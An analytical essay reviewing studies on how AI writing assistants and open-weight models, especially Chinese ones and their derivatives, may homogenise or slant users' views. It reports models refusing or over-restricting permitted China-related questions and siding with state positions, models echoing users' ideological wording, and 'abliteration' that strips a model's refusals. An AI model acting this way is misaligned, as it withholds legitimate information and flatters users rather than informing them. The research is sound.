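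Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested an assistant that had no instructions to favour any culture. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short English texts about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Of the 118, 65 had autocomplete from GPT-4o and the rest wrote without it.

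The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of this was general uniformity, since texts by people from the same country also became more alike. But the suggestions moved Indian texts towards unaided American writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved American texts towards unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12).

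A simple program that guessed each writer's country was right for 90.6% of texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of texts written with them. On the emails, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. That is barely better than the 55% it would have scored by guessing "Indian" for everyone who had suggestions. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts for writers from both countries.

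The essays about Diwali come closest to showing a change in framing without a change in opinion. One Indian participant who wrote alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with AI suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but wrote mostly about sweets, new clothes, gifts and family gatherings. Both called Diwali their favourite festival, but only the first presented it as a religious occasion.

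The suggestions changed how people described their topics more than which topics they chose. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first, but Indians chose it at about the same rate with suggestions (13.9%) as without (12.5%). A smaller share chose an Indian public figure with suggestions (44%) than without (54%), but with groups of 36 and 24 people, this difference could be due to chance. Participants accepted only 12.3% of all the suggestions they saw.

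The similarity results are less certain than they look because the statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, though all the texts come from 118 people. GPT-4o also supplied about half the text in the Indian participants' essays, so the essays partly reflect how GPT-4o describes Diwali, which may not be how the participants see it. A participant who was paid two dollars for the study may accept a generic sentence about the festival without changing how they celebrate it.

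### How readers see the writer

Readers can pick up a model's habits from a text even if its writer never adopts them. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating of the proposal, notes or full paragraph. The person could edit this version until it matched their opinion.

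Writers edited the model's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. But readers who did not know how the paragraphs had been written rated the same people as more extreme with AI help (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (7.8 points) and more optimistic (9.6 points). They also rated them as less angry and better educated. Many writers said they would object to seeming more extreme, yet warning writers about such effects did not make them edit more or choose the model's version less often.

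DeepSeek had nearly the same effects as the two American models. On the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. No two models produced significant changes in opposite directions. This fits Cowen's view that the leading models are alike, at least in tone and apparent confidence. Readers rated opinions, writing quality, personality, emotions and background, but not what the writer treated as the problem, so the experiment did not measure framing.

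In a later experiment, 8,798 other readers trusted the writers more, and found the text more persuasive, when the AI had distorted it more. So a manager who signs a model's memo without absorbing any of it may still influence the colleagues who read it.

### Does everyone start to think alike?

Sourati and colleagues make the broadest version of the argument. They think models are making people's language, perspectives and reasoning more uniform. Training favours common patterns over rare ones, and many people use the same few models. When people publish text written with those models, developers train new models on it, which reinforces the patterns.

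The type of reasoning at stake is more basic than political opinion. When researchers asked children to group animals, Native American Menominee children often put together species that share a habitat or depend on each other, while European-American children tended to use biological categories. Both ways are correct, but if a chatbot always sorted animals by species and family, children who used it might never learn the other way.

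In experiments on creativity, people who had help from ChatGPT produced more ideas and more detailed ones, but different people's ideas were more alike. Sourati and colleagues also report that when models polished essays, news articles and Reddit posts, it became harder to infer the writers' politics, personality or age from the text. The polishing made the writing more uniform but presumably didn't change the writers' politics.

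Other evidence concerns only the models. GPT-3.5's answers to values surveys varied less than people's did, but this doesn't show that its users' values have become less varied. One finding about people even gives some reason to doubt the argument. In a brain-imaging study, people who wrote with a model remembered less of their work and felt less ownership of it. Someone who barely recalls an essay doesn't seem especially likely to apply its reasoning elsewhere, although exposure can influence people without their remembering it.

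Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that some uniformity is useful, because very different ways of speaking and reasoning make it harder for people to coordinate. They also say that researchers lack long-term studies of how relying on models changes people's reasoning.

### Users who stay in charge

Data on everyday use suggest that most people do not accept what a model gives them as is. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude's website from April and May 2026. The user led and Claude assisted in 72% of them, while Claude worked largely alone in 18%. People most often reworked Claude's output to fit their needs. They used it unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial matters and 13% of those with the highest stakes.

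People also report checking a model's output. Of the 153 frequent chatbot users in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 67% said they verified outputs and 75% said they refined them, while 37% said they trusted them. This counts against the idea that users passively take in whatever a model writes, though their reports may not match their behavior.

Checking and editing a model's text protects less against its framing than against its errors, because a memo with one-sided framing may contain no errors. Participants in *Reactive Writers* edited their posts and felt in control, but they still built on the assistant's ideas.

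Vague requests also leave models room to choose a frame. Shao and colleagues found that most users stated vague, general goals and that, in 41% of conversations, users made almost no attempt to break the task into steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in about 400,000 coding sessions, where people mostly decided what to do and Claude mostly decided how. In the memo, the manager decides to ask whether the firm may copy, but the model's answer sets the order of the reasons.

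The model may not make these choices consistently when users leave them open. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied beginners who made charts with ChatGPT. In the 23 sessions where users neither specified a design nor questioned the output, ChatGPT gave 0.41 unrequested interpretations per response, compared with 0.16 in the other 37 sessions. It also made more inconsistent choices about how to analyse the data. A model that frames the same problem differently each time could confuse its users, but it would not lead them all to the same framing.

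### How often people ask for a judgement

People who have a model draft an email or look up a date still make most of the judgements themselves. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the best 2026 estimate of how often people ask for more than that. In roughly 6% of about 639,000 sampled conversations from March and April, users asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. This figure understates how often people ask for any kind of judgement, because it leaves out requests for general opinions and probably most business decisions, including the one in the memo.

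Surveys of people give higher figures for advice-seeking than counts of conversations do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, while 12% never did. 79% said they used one that often for information and explanations, and 54% for writing, editing or summarising. The two sources are compatible, since someone who asks for advice in three of 50 weekly conversations does so a few times a week but in only 6% of conversations. But the participants were heavy users, with 43% using chatbots several times a day.

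People seem to surrender their judgement completely only rarely. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for cases that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, including cases where people handed moral judgements to the model. Even the most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of user who submits feedback may also have changed. Users rated these cases higher than the average conversation.

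Claude itself sorted the conversations in all of these large samples. Anthropic (2026) warns that a badly worded instruction can put conversations in misleading categories and that these errors are hard to catch because researchers cannot read the conversations. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) lists practical guidance as a leading use of ChatGPT, alongside writing and seeking information. But OpenAI's broader "asking" category combines requests for judgement with requests for facts.

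None of these figures measures how often people let a model decide what the question is. Letting a model do so can help them. Anthropic reports that its newer models are better at looking past how a user first frames a question. When one user asked whether their text messages were clingy, Claude Opus 4.7 said they were not, but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described throughout the conversation. Anthropic cannot tell from its transcripts whether such advice changed anyone's mind.

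### Whole knowledge traditions

Zahra and colleagues suggest that when communities outside the West repeatedly hand thinking to models with foreign assumptions, they may come to see their own ways of knowing as less authoritative than the models' answers. They connect this to "epistemicide", the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos's term for Western science's destruction of other knowledge systems.

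Zahra and colleagues call their argument "theoretical rather than empirical" and present it as a hypothesis for future research. They did not study users in the communities they are concerned about, and the offloading studies they cite took place in Western countries.

Their own data concern the tests developers use to compare models. They examined all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge, which accepts only one answer to each question. One question is when the Colombian municipality of Sonsón was founded. The answer can be found in an official record, but the question leaves out the place's history before the municipality existed, and in this sense the test favours one frame for local history.

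Zahra and colleagues also say that every question requires English-language archives to verify, but their scores don't go that far. They gave every question a 1 for this feature, which their guide defines as mostly English sources with alternatives available. Even a test that did require English archives would only show what kind of knowledge OpenAI measures. Someone would have to ask people in Sonsón to find out whether they now trust a chatbot's history of the town over their grandparents'.

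## Does releasing the weights make a shift in worldview more likely?

Releasing a model's weights lets its slant spread further than it would through a closed service, often inside products that carry another company's name. It also lets others measure the slant and train much of it away. Which effect is larger depends on what adopters do, and the derivative models that researchers have examined usually kept some of the original slant. Even so, the average effect on a population's opinions is probably small.

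### Closed service or public weights

Suppose Moonshot AI had offered Kimi K3 only through its own website and programming interface. The table compares that choice with releasing the weights.

| Question | Closed service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the slant? | The provider, for every user at once | Anyone with the skill and hardware, in their own copy |
| Who can see it? | Outsiders can test the answers, but the model may change between tests | Outsiders can test a fixed copy and compare its weights with other versions |
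| Can the maker withdraw it? | Yes | No |
| How far can it spread unnamed? | Into products whose makers pay for access | Into any product that runs a copy or a derivative |

Access to the weights lets outsiders check exactly which parts of a model have changed. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared an Nvidia model with a modified copy and found that 100 of the model's 843 blocks of weights differed. Nobody outside OpenAI could make that comparison for two versions of ChatGPT. But as Willison points out, nobody can conclusively rule out a hidden influence while the training data stays secret.

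The maker of an open-weight model cannot withdraw old copies, so an old slant stays in use, but the maker also cannot make users switch to a stricter version. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, gives an example. In October and November 2025, people downloaded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 9.5 million times and built over 2,800 models on it, although Alibaba had already released the Qwen3 series. The older model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, while the Qwen3 model refused some questions that the older one had answered. A firm that kept its old copy therefore kept the less restrictive model, whereas users of a closed service would have had to accept the change.

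Releasing the weights also makes it easier to lose track of a model's origin. According to Colville and colleagues, Chinese developers tend to choose licences that do not require a company to say which model its product uses. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* names Airbnb and Uber among the American users of Qwen, a Chinese model. Researchers can sometimes work out which model another was built from without access to its weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to given texts, because a fine-tuned model's probabilities still reflect the examples its parent was trained on. Customers using a shop's help chat could not use this method, because the chat window doesn't display those probabilities.

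European law may discourage companies from correcting a slant. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that only offers someone else's model is a "deployer" with fairly light duties. If it renames the model or substantially retrains it, it takes on the heavier duties of a "provider". Colville and colleagues think this gives companies a reason to leave a Chinese model as it is, and they want the law to require companies to name the base model behind every product.

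### What derivative models inherit

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that restrictions in a model's weights carry over to every copy and derivative. Colville and colleagues looked for such restrictions in models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and foreign derivatives. They found no model completely free of "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's term for steering public opinion by selecting, presenting and suppressing information.

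One derivative of Qwen2.5 came from Abeja, a Japanese company that has received public grants to develop models. When the researchers asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, its response listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. One answer named Alibaba Cloud as the model's developer and added, "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." Its answer about a group of disputed islands depended on which names the researchers used. With only the Japanese name, Senkaku, the answer described the islands as under Japanese control, but when the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it described them as Chinese since ancient times.

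NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3, presents itself as the first language model aligned with Islamic law. When researchers asked it in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer. When they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. Other answers had clearly changed to suit local readers. When asked in Malay and Indonesian about gay rights, NurAI urged gay people to "turn towards Allah", while its English answer emphasised the difficulties they face.

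Kai-Fu Lee expects each region to add its own prohibitions to its models. NurAI fits that prediction, but its Malaysian rules did not replace Beijing's. Its answer to a question in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy objected that the "Islamic perspective" recognises the One-China principle. Open weights can therefore give a user two governments' slants at once. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5 whose answer in English described reported abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, but whose answer in Arabic called the same information unreliable.

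Kimi K2 suggests that people who download the weights do not always escape the worst censorship. The downloaded version of Kimi-K2-Thinking followed official Chinese positions closely. Moonshot's international website gave more balanced answers to some of the same questions, probably because it could search the web and cite groups such as Human Rights Watch. The website also cut off some answers midway. A company that downloads the weights avoids the cut-offs but has to supply its own sources.

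*Guided Intelligence* is a qualitative study and does not report what share of answers were slanted. The researchers repeated a question three times if they doubted the first answer. The main finding sets a strict standard, because a model that gave even one official-sounding answer would not count as "completely free" of guidance, and some American models would fail that test too. The study does show that slant can survive adaptation, since web text alone would be unlikely to lead a Japanese company's model to cite Alibaba and side with Beijing. It cannot show how often a user of Abeja's model would notice the slant.

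One explanation is that adopters change less of a model than its new name suggests. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) argues that fine-tuning mostly teaches style and format, so a "national" model keeps the knowledge and cultural assumptions of its base. Câmara's company is developing a rival design, and the paper has no new measurements of culture, but it does measure how efficiently models divide text into tokens in 31 languages. DeepSeek-V3 needs 7.69 times as many tokens for a passage in Amharic as for the same passage in English, but only 0.84 times as many in Chinese. Derivatives normally keep the base model's way of dividing text, so Amharic speakers in Ethiopia who pay by the token have a reason to write in English even when using a "national" model.

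Distillation can pass on a slant as well. Ko cites research which found that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs picked up its evasive answers to political questions.

### How much fine-tuning removes

Several companies report that they removed most of the slant from a Qwen model. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the company trained further "to reinforce Western values". *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) covers two more, from Interpretic AI and Hirundo.

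| Modified model | Test | Slanted or censored answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nous Research's Arete-27B | 803 prompts on seven subjects | 22% | 0.9% |
| Interpretic AI's Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder | 500 questions on China | 46.6% | 4.0% |

Nous Research published the most detail. For each prompt, it took two to four facts from a source article and had Grok 4.7 check whether the answer stated them. It also told Grok to quote any phrase in which the answer adopted the Chinese state's account. Arete-27B's average score for facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, so it still left out many of them. The teacher model for this American correction of a Chinese model was Inkling, whose own training had included text from a Kimi model, which is also Chinese.

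All three companies measured their own products, and two of them also wrote the questions. The article on Interpretic AI and Hirundo found no outside replication by 1 November. The drops are too large to be noise, but a model can do well on the kind of question its developer expected and still do badly on others. Ozerov found that some modified Qwen models leaned less towards China but that the original lean "can still creep out". Compression, which lets a model run on smaller computers, has also brought back censorship that developers had removed, according to research that Colville and colleagues cite.

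Slant also affects models that never write a reply. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) describes Hirundo's tests of small models that decide whether an AI system should answer a request. On a 100-point scale of how much a request should be restricted, Perplexity's model, which is built on Qwen, rated requests about China 16 points higher than similar requests about other places. Google's decision model showed a gap of 5.1 points and OpenAI's almost none. Hirundo's patches reduced the gap by 46% to 82% in 17 Qwen-based models. The company sells such corrections, but this is a good example of slant spreading without its source being named, since a person whose request is blocked has no way to connect the decision with Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

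The easiest modification, removing the internal pattern that produces refusals, works less well. Volunteers publish models modified this way, called "abliterated" models, and Ko tested one made from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with questions about Taiwan and the events of 1989. The original refused in 26 of its 243 answers to open questions, while the modified copy never refused. But when asked to judge the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the modified copy still answered yes with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. Lingua Sinica's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* reports that the China Media Project had noticed the same thing in DeepSeek. Someone who installs an "uncensored" model may trust it more and still get the official position.

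Giving the modified Qwen four sentences of instructions worked much better. Ko told it that its user was in Taiwan, that Taiwan has its own elected government, and that it could explain Beijing's claims but not state them as fact. On a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's), the model's score in Simplified Chinese rose from −0.15 to +0.95. The instructions contained the answers to many of the questions, and Ko expects that opposite instructions would have worked as well. Customers of closed services can usually write such instructions too, so this remedy does not depend on open weights.

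All of these tests measured official Chinese positions, censorship or restrictions. None of the companies checked whether its model would frame the memo on a competitor's outputs differently. Arete-27B comes closest because one of its seven subjects is the state versus the free market. But an answer can avoid official phrases and still start from the public interest instead of the contract.

### Switching models and echoing users

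Users can also switch models. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, the start-up founder bturtel doubts that China can use open models to set the world's standards, because switching may only require changing a single line of code. This is a good argument against lock-in, although a firm that has fine-tuned a model would have to fine-tune its replacement too. It is a weaker argument against slant, because people only switch for reasons they notice, and ChinaFile reported that even censorship was not deterring adopters.

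Competition between model makers might help more. Nous Research argues that the leading laboratories have remarkably similar worldviews, and that open weights let other companies produce models with different worldviews, so that AI systems do not all make the same mistake. If several models had unrelated slants, their effects on a population would partly cancel out. They would cancel out less while so many derivatives start from Qwen, unless their makers change its slant in different directions.

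A model may also take its user's side instead of its maker's. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call this "ideological mimicry" in *Framing the Narrative*. They asked seven open-weight and three closed models about ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote the questions in pairs that had the same meaning but used the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones.

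In written answers, which are closer to ordinary use, the rates were 9.8% and 1.2%. The 9.8% figure is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which AI judge scored the answers. Telling a model the user's politics had a larger effect than mentioning race, gender, age or education. For the open-weight models tested this way, answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, with the largest gap for Qwen 3.6 27B.

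These results suggest that a model that adopts each user's terms is more likely to reflect that user's worldview than to spread its maker's. In the memo example, a manager who asks about "copying a rival's work" might get a memo about theft, while one who asks about "learning from public tools" might get one about the common good. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not test such questions, or whether the answers affected anyone's opinions.

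The difference between open and closed models probably has little to do with releasing weights. Several of the open-weight models were older or smaller than the closed ones, and nearly all the closed models' reversals in multiple-choice answers came from one model, GPT-6 Luna. The models also followed one side's wording more than the other's. Compared with neutral survey questions, wording from the side that liberals tend to favour moved answers by 0.74 points, while wording from the other side moved them by 0.23. A model can therefore follow a user's wording and still have a slant, which may matter most to users who have no view or vocabulary of their own on a subject.

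### From one user to a population

A simple formula combines the main steps:

average shift = share of users who switch × share of their use on contested questions × shift per user × share that persists

"Shift per user" means how far people's opinions would move if all their use of the model concerned contested questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of users switch to a new model, 10% of their use is on contested questions, the shift per user is 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and 30% of the change persists. The average shift is then 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0045 points, equivalent to about one person in 220 moving by a full point and nobody else moving. Half a point is a generous assumption, because an autocomplete assistant moved opinions by about that much when researchers had told it to take one side.

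The shift per user must be the new model's effect minus the effect of whatever it replaces. If the new model moves opinions by 0.5 points and the old one moved them by 0.4 in the same direction, the switch adds only 0.1, and the average shift falls to 0.0009. If the old model moved opinions by 0.2 in the opposite direction, the difference is 0.7 and the average shift is 0.0063. For people who used no model before, the comparison is with their newspapers, teachers and neighbours, which is the comparison Cowen makes.

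Releasing the weights has an even smaller effect, because some people would have used the same model as a closed service. If 6% would have done so, the closed service alone would have produced a shift of 0.0009 points, and the release adds the other 0.0036. Fine-tuning reduces the effect further. If half of the released model's users got a version with nine tenths of the slant removed, the total shift with the release would fall from 0.0045 to about 0.0025 points.

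The formula could also underestimate the shift. Its figure of 30% for how much persists is close to what researchers found a month or two after a single conversation. If daily use kept the whole shift in place, the average would be 0.015 points. Text that people write with a model can also influence other readers and later models. If each round of influence is a fraction r as large as the one before, the total is the first shift divided by (1 − r). With r at 0.5, the total doubles to 0.03 points. No one has measured r for opinions, and a value close to 1 would make even a tiny first shift large.

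The formula also assumes that effects grow in proportion to exposure, but they did not in the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments.

An average also hides differences between groups. If a legal department switches to one model and uses it only for disputes about copying, the same half-point shift and persistence produce an average of 0.15 points for that department, more than 30 times the figure for the population. Echo can leave the average at zero while two groups grow apart, if a model moves people on the left further left and people on the right further right.

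### Whether public debate narrows

In *Epistemic Subordination*, Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue that generative AI makes the majority's way of knowing the default and every other way a deviation. They think the main harm is to the range of ideas available to a society, which measuring shifts in average opinion would not reveal.

Their argument has three steps. First, developers train models mostly on internet text, in which the languages and assumptions of dominant groups prevail. Second, training compresses this text into billions of numbers that nobody can trace back to their sources, which makes the dominance of those languages and assumptions irreversible. Third, methods for aligning a model with human values change its answers but not the information it learned in training. Minority ideas remain in the training data, but the model's ordinary answers seldom start from them.

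Abiri and Towfigh think this matters for democracy because free speech needs more than permission to speak. They cite *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy*, a 2012 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that broadcasting should reflect "the variety of opinions encountered in the society". A government can require a television channel to present opposing views, but a model has no editor whose decisions a regulator could review. A religious school can choose the books in its library, but an AI-assisted curriculum also brings in secular Western reasoning, and the school cannot afford to train its own model. Abiri and Towfigh therefore want the law to govern how companies build models, including which training data they choose.

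Open weights partly address this, because the school can adapt an existing model, as NurAI's makers did, instead of paying for one from scratch. NurAI's advice in Malay on homosexuality certainly differed from the secular Western default. But its official Chinese answers fit the claim that later training leaves part of the underlying model unchanged.

Arete-27B and Ko's four sentences of instructions both changed a model's answers considerably, which counts against the word "irreversible". Abiri and Towfigh could respond that only the outputs changed, but readers see only outputs. If a model answered differently on every subject, it would be hard to say how the old default still governed its answers. Abiri and Towfigh's argument is stronger as a point about effort. The majority gets answers that suit it without doing anything, while a minority has to know about the default, write instructions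 or pay for training, and then check the result in its own language.

Mimicry is harder to reconcile with a single narrow debate, because people who use different terms get different answers. A society may then have several separate conversations, which is also bad for debate but is not homogenisation. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note that they did not compare models with social media or other personalised sources. *Epistemic Subordination* is a legal essay and does not measure public debate before and after people began to use these models.

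If the leading American models share one outlook, Chinese releases could widen the range of views. So far they seem to do this mainly on subjects where Beijing has an official position. On family, gender and sexuality, they mostly give the same answers as American models. Adding the Party's view of Taiwan, but no new ideas about how to raise children or share inventions, would make debate only slightly more varied.
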